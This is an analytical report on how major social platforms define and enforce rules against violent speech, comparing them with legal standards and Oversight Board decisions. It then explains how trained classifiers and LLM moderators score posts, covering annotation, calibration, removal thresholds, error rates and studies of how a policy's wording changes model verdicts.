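Meta announced in the last line of its 19 March 2026 integrity report that it would "remove QAnon and Antifa content when combined with content-level threat signals". It did not explain in the report what those signals were. QAnon is a far-right conspiracy theory. Antifa, short for antifascist, is a loose movement without leaders or formal membership.

The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* describes internal policy documents that explain which signals count under Meta's rules. Some are obvious, such as a plan to bring a weapon to an event. Others are a picture of a weapon, a reference to arson, theft or vandalism, "military language", and references to historical or recent violence, including historic wars and battles. Penalties for breaking Meta's rules range from hiding a comment to banning the account.

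As The Intercept points out, Meta could apply its internal rule to a post that compares today's antifa movement with the fight against fascism in the Second World War. It could also apply the rule to an antifa group's invitation to commemorate the Battle of Cable Street, where Londoners blocked a fascist march in 1936. The ordinary checklist for veiled threats requires a contextual signal, such as a complaint from the target, in addition to a historical reference, but the internal rule accepts the word "antifa" in place of that signal.

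Meta's spokesperson Erica Sackin pointed to the sentence in the March report when asked about the rule. Meta did not respond when The Intercept asked whether it had discussed the rule with the Trump administration, which had designated antifa a domestic terrorist organisation in September 2025. The timing suggests that the government influenced the rule but doesn't prove it. Meta had restricted both movements since 2020, and it presented the 2026 change as moving enforcement from one policy to another. Judging individual posts by their signals may even be milder than treating a whole movement as a banned organisation. That depends largely on how often Meta applies the vaguer signals, which the documents don't show.

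Meta's public standard doesn't mention antifa, so even a careful reader won't learn that the word matters. A state that restricted speech this way would fail the legality part of the Covenant's three-part test.

### Targets that users may threaten

The Brandenburg test applies in the same way regardless of whom a speaker wants a crowd to attack. Meta's rules depend partly on the target, because the company allows some threats against "terrorists and other violent actors". It treats sentences such as "Terrorists deserve to be killed" as non-credible unless it has specific evidence to the contrary.

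On Meta's platforms, who counts as a violent actor depends largely on a list of organisations and people, which Meta divides into two tiers. Tier 1 includes hate groups, criminal organisations and terrorist groups, among them those that the US government designates as terrorist. Tier 2 includes armed groups that fight soldiers without intentionally targeting civilians. Users may not "glorify" anyone on the list. Meta's definition of glorifying includes arguing that a listed group's violence had a moral or political justification, although *Brandenburg* protects abstract arguments of that kind.

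According to the Oversight Board's *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan’s Conflict* (2024), Meta described the exception as allowing users to call for serious violence against a listed group, hope for it or threaten it conditionally, but not to announce that they will commit it themselves. Instructions for making weapons are still forbidden, whoever the target is. The Board therefore upheld the removal of a post that explained how to make and throw a Molotov cocktail and wished victory to the Sudanese army.

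Meta bans calls for violence but makes an exception for those aimed at groups on its list of dangerous organisations. It added the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, to that list on 11 August 2023. A Sudanese user who wrote "Kill the RSF" would have broken the rule in July and complied with it in September. The Oversight Board criticised the exception because Meta does not publish the list, which leaves users no reliable way to know whether such a post is allowed.

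The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) deals with the same problem during the last days of Bashar al-Assad's rule. In late November 2024 a self-described journalist posted a speech by a commander of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the rebel group leading the offensive. The commander told his fighters to "attack your enemies and suffocate them" and told Assad's soldiers that they could only die, flee or defect. Meta removed the video within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views. On 7 December, the day before HTS took Damascus, another page posted a photograph of the HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with text urging his men to waste no bullets "except in the chests of your enemy". Meta's automated systems removed it within minutes.

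Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) was on the UN and US terrorist lists and in Tier 1 of Meta's list of dangerous organizations. Meta treats sharing a Tier 1 group's statements as support unless the post has a clear purpose, such as news reporting or condemnation, and by default it removes posts whose purpose is unclear. The Oversight Board agreed that both posts broke this rule and the rule on violence and incitement, but most members wanted them restored under Meta's allowance for newsworthy content.

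The majority used the Rabat factors to reach that view. The commanders clearly wanted their fighters to kill, but nothing showed that the users who shared the speeches had the same intent. The users also had little direct influence over their audiences, and the fighters were unlikely to attack anyone because of a Facebook post. Civilians had few other sources on the offensive because Assad controlled the traditional media.

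A minority replied that the posts relayed orders to kill from powerful leaders to highly compliant militants, with no commentary and almost nothing that would help a civilian stay safe. The minority is probably right that the posts gave civilians little safety information. But the majority has the stronger case on the likelihood of harm, because an army already advancing on Damascus did not need Facebook users to pass on its orders.

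The rule that all the members had to apply favoured one side. The Oversight Board noted that users could call for violence against HTS but not against Assad's regular army, however either side behaved. Assad's forces and their allies had killed most of the war's hundreds of thousands of victims. In February 2025, after al-Sharaa had become interim president, Meta issued confidential guidance that let users share his official statements. The guidance became public only when the Board announced the cases. The United States took HTS off its list of foreign terrorist organisations that July, and Meta was still considering whether to do the same when the Board ruled in October.

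### The rules of X, YouTube and TikTok

Of the other three platforms, only X makes likelihood part of its rule. X's *Violent Content* (2025) prohibits violent speech that the company considers "high in severity and likelihood of harm". But its examples include hoping that somebody dies or falls ill, which weakens the requirement because a stranger's wish doesn't make illness more likely. X allows figures of speech and satire that express a viewpoint instead of instigating "actionable violence". This exception probably covers most chants like post B.

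X may also leave a post online but show it to fewer people, an option that suits post C. It may do this when the target is unclear, when the writer uses coded language to incite violence indirectly, or when the writer is reacting with outrage to people who have done major harm.

YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* has a narrower rule on incitement, which prohibits inciting others to commit violent acts "against individuals or a defined group of people". Its examples are encouraging people to go to a particular place to commit violence, to commit it at a particular time, or to target particular people. Any one of these is enough, and post D has at least two. Because the rule specifies violence against people, it is less clear whether it covers a call to burn down an empty ministry. YouTube may make exceptions for educational or documentary material, campaign speeches and parliamentary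 proceedings. A documentary maker usually has to supply the context in the video itself, although for footage of civil unrest YouTube may also consider the title and description.

Like Meta, YouTube has stricter rules for certain organisations. Its *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy* draws on US and UN designations, among other factors, and bans praising or justifying these groups' violence. A provision in YouTube's *Hate speech policy* is closer to the Rabat test. It allows YouTube to penalise a creator in rare cases when they expose a protected group to physical danger because of the local social or political context.

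TikTok's rule was broader in the version that took effect in September 2025. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026) reproduces that version for California's attorney general. It banned threatening people or "expressing a desire to physically harm" them, calling for violent attacks and praising violence. It also banned promoting theft or the destruction of property, so "We should burn the ministry down" would break it even in an essay about resisting tyranny. Users could discuss groups that mainly attack state forces, but not promote or praise their violence. Too Long Didn't Read, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *Community Guidelines* (2026) that TikTok announced new guidelines would replace this version on 24 September 2026.

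The 2025 version of TikTok's rules contained a test much like a court's for deciding when to alert the police, but not when to remove posts. TikTok reports threats of death or serious injury to the police if they are "specific, credible, and imminent".

### Legal elements in the four rules

The table compares the platforms' main rules on violent speech with the elements that courts consider.

| Legal element | Meta | X | YouTube | TikTok (2025 version) |
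|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Replaces it with the form of the sentence: a plan, call, hope or condition | Replaces it with explicit wording; allows figures of speech that express a viewpoint | Replaces it with words that encourage others to be violent | Replaces it with words that threaten, call for or praise violence |
| Imminence | Drops it, except as one possible signal of a veiled threat | Drops it | Replaces it with a stated time, which is one sign among several | Drops it for removals; keeps it for reports to the police |
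| Likelihood | Keeps it, as credibility, for threats to injure public figures; drops it for threats to kill | Keeps it in name, but also bans wishes | Drops it | Drops it for removals; keeps it, as credibility, for reports to the police |
| Speaker | Drops it, except for listed groups and their members | Drops it | Drops it, except for listed groups and their members | Drops it, except for violent or hateful groups and people |
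| Reach | Drops it | Replaces it with placement: stricter in profiles and live video | Drops it | Drops it |
| Target | Keeps it and varies protection by type of target | Keeps it; may only limit reach if the target is unclear | Keeps it: individuals or a defined group | Keeps it loosely: people or property |

Most platform rules do not depend on how many people see a post, but platforms use that number to decide what to review. TikTok, for example, may send videos with many views to its moderators. The same written rule applies to a preacher with a million followers and a teenager with none, but moderators are more likely to check the preacher's video.

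### What EU and UK law add

BusinessGhana's *TikTok’s new guidelines add subtle changes* names the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act among the laws that have led some platforms to revise their policies. Both laws push companies to remove illegal incitement and protect lawful speech.

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and to member states. Anyone can notify a platform of a post they believe is illegal, and a platform that ignores a well-founded notice may become liable for the post. The act also requires platforms to apply their own rules with due regard for freedom of expression, give users reasons for a removal, and let them appeal. The largest platforms must assess the risks of their services spreading illegal content and harming free expression.

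The UK act requires services to take down illegal posts, including threats to kill and speech that stirs up racial hatred, once they know of them. Services must also have particular regard to freedom of expression. A service must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the writer's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. Companies therefore have to judge intent, which their own rules largely let them avoid.

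Platforms can often rely on their own rules instead of the law. Where a rule is broader than the law, a platform can remove a post without deciding whether a court would convict its author. In the EU's public database of removals, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) shows that TikTok took down a post somebody had reported in May. TikTok said the post broke its terms on harassment, not that it was illegal.

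National laws can also be stricter than a platform's rules. In the second half of 2025, Meta restricted more than 27 million items that met its own standards but broke a country's law. The total covers every kind of law, and automated blocking in Indonesia strongly affects it.

### Why platforms set a lower bar

The companies prohibit more than the law does mainly to prevent violence. Meta wants to stop "potential offline violence", and a post can circulate for weeks before a reader acts on it, so imminence is a poor guide to that risk. X also wants to avoid normalizing violence, and says that not every user wants to encounter it. Rules about wording are also easier to apply consistently, since two moderators are more likely to agree that a sentence is conditional than that a distant crowd was about to riot.

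Meta requires users who quote a listed group to state their purpose. It told the Oversight Board that the group could otherwise get around the ban by spreading its messages through other people's accounts.

The Board's majority answered that a user in a dictatorship may have good reason to leave the caption blank. Assad's government arrested people for what they posted, and local readers could often understand posts that puzzled outsiders. Meta also gave both users severe strikes, stopped them from broadcasting live and reduced their pages' visibility while the government was falling. The newsworthiness allowance did little to correct such mistakes, because Meta granted it only 32 times in the year to June 2024 and never for Syria in the months before Assad fell.

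The Intercept also expects enforcement to be erratic when the subject is politics, because low-paid contractors and error-prone software have to apply signals as loose as "military language". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, by contrast, complains that Meta leaves too many threats online. According to The Star, it found that comments inciting violence against Donald Trump surged after Meta relaxed its moderation, in addition to the rise in threats against members of Congress. Both criticisms can be right, because a company can write a broad rule and enforce it inconsistently.

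Preventing violence is a good reason to remove post D without waiting for proof that the arsonists are on their way, but a much weaker reason to remove a bitter hope or a conditional sentence about a head of state. Meta already requires a threat to injure a public figure to be credible before it removes the post. If it required the same for threats to kill a public figure, it could still remove a serious plot, and a sentence like Watts's would be more likely to stay up.

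## How a trained classifier turns a post into a decision

A person deciding whether a threat is credible can look for signs that the writer is serious, but a trained classifier can use only what it learned from thousands of posts that people labelled in advance. The labels therefore affect its decisions more directly than the wording of the published policy does.

### Writing the labels and collecting the posts

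A company or research team starts by turning the policy into a question that annotators, the people who label posts, can answer. "Does this post incite violence?" is too vague, because one annotator would say yes to the chant "Death to the president!" and another no. The instructions have to settle whether slogans and conditional threats count, and how to label a news report that quotes a threat. Users rarely see these instructions, which decide many cases that the public rules leave open.

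Next, the team needs posts to label. Random sampling is impractical because violations are rare. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that violent hate speech made up 0.025% of posts on Twitter (now X). At that rate, a team would have to label about four million random posts to find 1,000 examples. Most teams instead search for likely keywords or collect comments from threads about riots and elections, so their datasets contain a much higher share of violent posts than a platform does.

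*BanglaNLP at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023) compares several models on a public dataset of violence-inciting text in Bengali, which has three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Training texts | Development texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violence | Non-violent subjects, including discussion of social rights | 1,389 | 717 |
| Passive violence | Derogatory language, abuse or slang aimed at people or communities | 922 | 417 |
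| Direct violence | Explicit threats of violence | 389 | 196 |

Researchers fit a model to the training texts and use the development texts to compare versions of it. The passive class covers much more than incitement. In one comment with that label, the writer insults a group of students and tells them that innocent people die because of what they do at university. The comment is abusive, but it contains no threat or call to act.

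Another text in the passive class means roughly "If votes are stolen, there will be killing", which could be a prediction, a warning or a threat. The paper also prints a reworded version, apparently created as extra training data, that means "If you steal votes, you will be killed". This version is much closer to a direct threat but is still labeled passive.

The classes in a newer dataset are closer to the legal categories. *Politically Aggressive Bengali Dataset* (Hossain, 2026) describes 2,901 political texts from Facebook and YouTube. Annotators first separated aggressive texts from the rest, then divided the aggressive ones into incitement to assassination, to communal violence (violence between religious or ethnic groups) and to rebellion. The rebellion class could cause trouble for protesters because, unless the guidelines are strict, annotators may put any demand for a government's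 fall into it. The label also doesn't record whether an uprising was imminent or likely.

### When annotators disagree

Researchers measure agreement among annotators with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90% of posts but would agree on 80% by chance because most posts are harmless, kappa is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

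Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50. Two annotators then decided whether each hateful tweet was violent, meaning that it contained a direct threat or an explicit call for physical harm or extermination. Kappa for that decision was about 0.79 in French and Indonesian but only 0.39 in the United States sample, a rough figure because it rests on 137 tweets. Even so, people with written definitions and training often disagreed about whether a hateful tweet was also violent.

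Teams usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. If two annotators call post C, "They will pay for this", a threat and the third reads it as a promise to sue, the training data labels it a threat, as if all three had agreed. Some teams keep the proportion instead and train the model on a target of 0.67. Neither method helps when all the annotators lack the same knowledge, such as familiarity with a dialect.

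### Why the labels leave out intent

Adding more annotators can't supply facts missing from the post. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* examines 42 datasets of hate speech, bullying and similar abuse. Twenty mention intent somewhere in their instructions or definitions, though a single use of the word "intention" in a definition was enough to count. Only 15 provided annotators with any context, such as the surrounding conversation or details of the author's account, and only 14 had annotators identify the target. Three datasets met all three criteria.

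The review also covers 168 papers on detection models, published between 2013 and early 2024. Sixteen of the models used information about the user, and just two took account of a platform's rules. Because of its cut-off date, the review contains little about LLM moderators, which are large language models that judge posts against a written policy.

Intent labels are missing partly because annotators need context to judge intent. Reading a whole conversation takes longer than reading a single comment, and giving annotators a user's history raises privacy problems. Context can also lower agreement, since two people may interpret the same conversation differently, and dataset creators want high agreement because it makes their labels look reliable. The review points out that missing context also causes some disagreements, so high agreement on isolated posts may only mean that the annotators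 all made the same guess.

The review recommends giving annotators the conversation, the user's history and the platform's norms, along with a set of questions to consider before they start labelling. It also recommends building detection models that look up relevant context, such as a user's past interactions, and explain their results, and combining automated systems with user reports. It suggests that platforms ask people about their purpose before they post, which would create direct evidence of intent.

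Someone planning to burn down a hostel won't say so in a pop-up window that asks about their purpose. A journalist under a dictatorship may also have good reason not to answer, as the Oversight Board's majority recognised in the Syrian cases. Checking the earlier conversation is more promising. If post C follows a long exchange about suing the police, a reader can tell what "pay" means. But the platform would have to search protesters' earlier messages, which many of them would regard as surveillance.

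### Training and calibration

Developers usually begin with a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. The program splits a post into words and parts of words and converts them into lists of numbers. It then combines those numbers so that the representation of "burn" depends on the words around it. A final layer reduces everything to one number, z, and a formula converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

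p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When z is 0 the score is 0.5, and when z is 3 it is about 0.95.

During training, an algorithm compares the model's score for each post, p, with the annotators' label and calculates a penalty. The penalty is −ln(p) for a post labelled as a violation and −ln(1 − p) for a permitted one. A labelled violation that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 gets 2.30. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalties, and usually goes through the whole dataset several times. The procedure does not measure how imminent or likely violence is. If most of the posts labelled as incitement mention marches, the model will learn to give higher scores to posts about marches.

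Khondoker, Taufik and colleagues (2025), in *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context*, trained a Bengali model to recognise communal violence, using a different dataset of 12,791 comments. Experts had checked the labels over several rounds. About 65% of the comments were non-violent. The rarest class, violence against people because of their language, region or culture, made up 1.3% of the violent comments, or roughly 60.

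The researchers tried using software to create more examples of the rare classes, but one method scrambled "May Goddess Durga destroy these demons" into "Mother, all demons may Durga do this". They eventually added 1,794 comments by other means and combined several models. Macro-F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.63. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 averages F1 across the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

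The classifier made some of the remaining errors with high confidence. Khondoker and colleagues traced part of the problem to the underlying language model, which did not reliably separate communal terms from closely related words that have nothing to do with communal conflict. High-confidence errors are worse than low-confidence ones because platforms use the score to decide whether a person should review the post.

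A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the posts scoring 0.8 are violations. Developers check this by having people label a fresh sample of posts, grouping the posts by score and counting the violations in each group. If the scores are too extreme, a common correction called temperature scaling divides z by a constant before the program converts it into a score. With a constant of 2, a z of 3 becomes 1.5 and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.82, but the order of the posts stays the same.

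Calibration holds only for the mix of posts in the sample. Direct violence makes up 14% of the Bengali training texts in *BanglaNLP at BLP-2023 Task 1*. Suppose a model calibrated on that mix gives a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, to a post on a platform where only 0.1% of posts are violent. Before anyone reads a text, the odds that it is violent are about 0.168 in the dataset and 0.001 on the platform, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.001 / 0.168, or about 0.054, which is a probability of 5%. The calculation assumes that violent posts are similar in both places, and that harmless posts are too, but it shows how far off a company can be if it skips this correction.

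### Choosing a threshold

If the score is a true probability, a company can work out when removal makes sense. Let C_FP be the cost of removing a permitted post and C_FN the cost of leaving up a violation. Removing a post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because that is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the damage it does. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

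(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the company considers a missed call to violence four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. The company would then remove many posts that are probably lawful. If it considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8.

Any threshold t implies a judgment about how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation, even though nobody can say how many silenced marches are as bad as one burned hostel. The same formula gives this ratio as t / (1 − t), so a company that removes posts only above 0.95 treats one wrongful removal as being as bad as 19 missed violations. The harm also depends on the post and the timing. Missing an insult does far less harm than missing post D, the call to burn the hostel, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each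 policy. Wrongful removals do more harm in the days before a demonstration.

The company can also send the post to a human reviewer. Suppose it assigns a loss of 4 to a wrongful removal, 1 to a miss, and 0.2 to a review, and that reviewers are always right. Review is then better than leaving the post up when p is above 0.2, and better than automatic removal when p is below 0.95.

When no reviewers are free, the company can demote the post instead. If demotion prevents half the harm of a violation and does a quarter as much harm to a permitted post as removal would, its expected harm is 0.5p + (1 − p). Demotion is then the least harmful automatic option when p is between about 0.67 and 0.86.

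| Probability of violation | If a reviewer is free | If no reviewer is free |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Leave up | Leave up |
| 0.20 to 0.67 | Review | Leave up |
| 0.67 to 0.86 | Review | Demote |
| 0.86 to 0.95 | Review | Remove |
| Above 0.95 | Remove | Remove |

With these costs, a shortage of reviewers affects every post scored between 0.20 and 0.95. An ambiguous post like C would probably fall in that range, so the decision on it could depend on how busy the reviewers were that day. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which makes review less valuable than it is in the table.

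### Matching posts against known violations

A platform can recognise copies of banned material without estimating a probability. It keeps a bank of fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from images, videos or text. One kind of fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Another kind changes only slightly when someone crops or recolours a picture. For this kind, the software counts how many digits differ between two fingerprints and treats them as a match if the count is below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures that look similar.

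Matching is quick and consistent, but a mistake about one item applies to every copy. Fingerprints contain no information about why a person shared an image, so if a reviewer wrongly adds a protest poster to the bank, the software may delete it from the organisers' page, a newspaper's report and a post criticising it.

### What happens when violations are rare

Even a very good classifier makes many mistakes when the content it looks for is rare. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts in a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, incite violence. A classifier with 90% recall correctly flags 9,000 of these. If it also flags 1% of the 9.99 million permitted posts, that adds 99,900 false positives. Its precision is then 9,000 / (9,000 + 99,900), or about 8%.

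Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to about 47%, so more than half of the flagged posts are still lawful. Suppose the police kill somebody and people write a million extra posts about it, all angry but lawful. These posts look more like incitement than everyday posts do, so the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them.

| Situation | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
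| False-positive rate of 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1%, plus a million angry lawful posts | 9,000 | 29,990 | 23% |

Precision falls by half even though the software and threshold are the same, and two-thirds of the false positives are now posts about the killing. Real incitement might also increase. If it doubled, the classifier would correctly flag 18,000 posts and precision would be about 38%, still lower than on an ordinary day. A threshold that works well in a quiet week can be much too low during a protest.

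Violations are rarer in practice than in the example. Tonneau and colleagues estimated a prevalence of 0.025% for violent hate speech. At that rate, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only 18%.

### A test on one day of Twitter

Most published tests use datasets with an artificially high share of violations. To avoid this, Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. They sampled 540,000 original tweets, covering eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries where most tweets were in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

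The researchers then tested widely used open hate-speech models in each language, along with Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity and attacks on identity. Perspective did best in all eight languages, but its average precision ranged from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French, with 0.11 in English. Average precision summarises what share of the posts a model flags are real violations as its threshold falls and it catches more of them. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing about 0.003 on this data. Google has announced that it will close Perspective at the end of 2026.

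GPT-5.1, a large language model from OpenAI, caught a large share of the hateful tweets but also flagged so many non-hateful tweets that its precision was very low. The researchers gave it a short definition and no labelled examples, and newer models may do better.

Many of the false positives were angry or obscene tweets that did not attack a protected group. These made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Others quoted hateful language to report or discuss it. A classifier could make the same errors when a protester swears at the police or repeats an official's threat in order to condemn it.

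The models were much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so human reviewers could find many of them by reading the highest-scoring tweets first. In a simulation where three people read each selected tweet, at 100 tweets an hour, a moderation staff of the size the company reported in 2023 would have prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages.

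Preventing 80% of that engagement in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one reader per tweet instead of three, it would take about 7,200 positions and 2.6% of revenue. For English alone, with three readers, it would cost 1.3% of revenue. These sums are affordable partly because a few tweets attract most of the attention. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that hardly anyone saw, would cost 16.6% of revenue.

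Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how companies spend their money, not because of technological limits. The case is strong for English and German, where moderation would cost far less than the maximum fines under British and German law. It is weaker for Arabic, which would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result. The simulation assumes that reviewers always decide correctly and act before a tweet spreads, although the study's own annotators agreed with each other only moderately. The study covers only attacks on protected groups, so a call to kill a president would not count as hateful unless it also attacked such a group.

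The study also found very little enforcement. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and users had probably deleted some of the missing ones themselves. Violent tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful ones, and several that openly called for mass violence stayed up. Scams and adult content disappeared far more often. A platform can therefore miss most real calls to violence while its classifiers mislabel angry but permitted posts as hate.

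### Meta's higher thresholds since January 2025

When Meta cut back its automated detection in January 2025, it also raised the thresholds of the filters it kept. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content" and would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Truth on the Market's *Meta's Announcement the Return of Online Free Speech* (2025) quotes him calling this a trade-off. In the threshold formula, Meta increased the weight it gives to a wrongful removal.

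Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam campaigns. It then raised its thresholds, switched off systems that made too many errors and in some cases required several layers of review. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the US reduction at more than 75%, and by the third quarter Meta reported a reduction of more than 90% worldwide.

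A company can reduce its mistaken removals by taking down fewer posts, without improving its classifier. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Some of that drop may reflect looser rules as well as higher thresholds.

Meta's figures suggest that most of the improvement came from fewer removals. Mistakes made up between 10% and 20% of removals in December 2024 and about 9% on Facebook in the first half of 2026. If the two estimates are comparable, the error rate fell by roughly half at most, much less than 90%. The rest of the improvement would have to come from Meta removing far fewer posts. That still benefits people whose lawful posts stay up, but more violations may have stayed up too.

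Meta says the amount of violating content people saw stayed about the same in most categories. The main exceptions in early 2025 were on Facebook, where bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, that category had reached 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, and Meta attributed the latest rise to real-world events.

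The long-term trend is hard to interpret because Meta also changed how it measures violations. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes Meta as saying that increases in the third quarter of 2025 were "largely due to" changes in reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta has since said it will use AI to help measure prevalence in future reports, which will make comparisons with earlier years even harder.

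The violent and graphic content category mostly covers disturbing images, such as footage of injuries, rather than calls to violence. The closest outside evidence on threats is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count of comments about members of Congress, but that count can't isolate the effect of higher thresholds. Meta could establish much of that effect by running its old and new thresholds on the same random sample of posts, having people check the results, and publishing the false positives and false negatives for incitement alone.

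## Language models that apply a written policy

An LLM moderator is a large language model that judges each post against a written policy. When a company changes its rule on incitement, it only has to revise the policy text. With a classifier trained on labeled posts, people have to relabel the posts and engineers have to retrain the classifier.

### From policy text to verdict

An LLM moderator receives a prompt that contains the policy, the post and instructions for answering. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) published the prompt they wrote for posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. It starts by assigning the model the role of expert content moderator. It then provides Bluesky's community guidelines, a numbered list of labels such as "threat" and "rude", and the post's text and pictures. It ends with instructions to give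 the code for one label and a confidence score from 1 to 5. In some tests, the researchers sent a second request for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy.

For post C, "They will pay for this", a model might return the code for a threat, a confidence score of 3 and, on request, an explanation that the writer wants revenge on the police. The score is not a calibrated probability, so a company would have to check it against human labels before using it to set a threshold.

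Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify explain in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) that an LLM moderator is given the policy in its prompt, whereas older classifiers learn it from labelled posts. They see speed as the main advantage of using an LLM. An engineer could make a change like Meta's 2023 exception for calls to kill Sudan's Rapid Support Forces by editing a line of the prompt.

A company can just as easily restrict political speech quietly. Meta's internal rule on the word "antifa" would fit in a few sentences of a prompt that users never see.

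Palla and colleagues also point out that a badly phrased sentence in a prompt can affect every post that the model judges. A large labelled dataset is less vulnerable because thousands of correct labels dilute the mistakes of a few annotators who misunderstand the rule.

### The same rule in different words

Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's phrasing affects a model's accuracy. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed into a music platform and moderators had labelled. The model was given several versions of one policy, all with nearly the same meaning. One version had different punctuation, one used bullet points and sections, one was shorter, one was wordier, and one used simple language meant for human annotators. The model was most accurate with the bullet-point version and least accurate with the wordy one. Its accuracy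 also changed when the researchers converted the policy from plain text into the data formats XML, YAML or JSON.

The version with altered punctuation was right 78.90% of the time and the shorter version 78.97%, which is no meaningful difference. Yet the model gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Two prompts that each judge 79 posts in 100 correctly could disagree on as many as 42 if they never make a mistake on the same post. A company that compares only overall accuracy won't notice these disagreements, even though the choice of prompt may decide whether a particular post stays up.

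Adding new information to the policy, such as more facts and examples, improved accuracy on average, though not equally for every category. Extra detail that only makes the policy longer seems to reduce accuracy.

Requests for playlists are seldom political, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model. Two newer models seemed much more consistent when Majumdar and colleagues gave them increasingly detailed versions of Bluesky's policy. On random posts, 95% to 96% of their decisions about whether to flag a post stayed the same. But about 97% of those posts were harmless, so a model could be that consistent overall and still reverse its decisions on many of the difficult ones.

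Palla and colleagues recommend that companies test several phrasings of each policy, keep a collection of difficult cases, such as satire and regional references, and record every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether a wrongful removal came from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both. They also worry that policy writers will come to prefer rules that a model can process easily. This risk is especially high for rules on protest, because intent and the likelihood of violence are hard to judge from text.

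### Instructions and examples on Bluesky

In their comparison, published in September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues guided models in two ways. In the instruction-driven method, the model reads the policy. In the example-driven method, it reads short definitions of the labels, ten posts that Bluesky had marked with each label, and ten safe posts. The examples are part of the prompt, so neither method involves training.

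The researchers assembled 4,000 posts in four equal sets:

- random posts
- posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations
- posts that closely resembled those but had no label
- posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets, universities and NGOs

Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.81, which is high for this kind of work. The researchers found violations in 2.7% of the random posts, 84% of the labelled ones, 35% of the lookalikes and none of the organisations' posts.

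The team tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two commercial ones. The table compares how the best open models, the commercial models and Bluesky's own mix of software and human moderators did on the random posts. The models had the full policy to work from.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
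| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba, open) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

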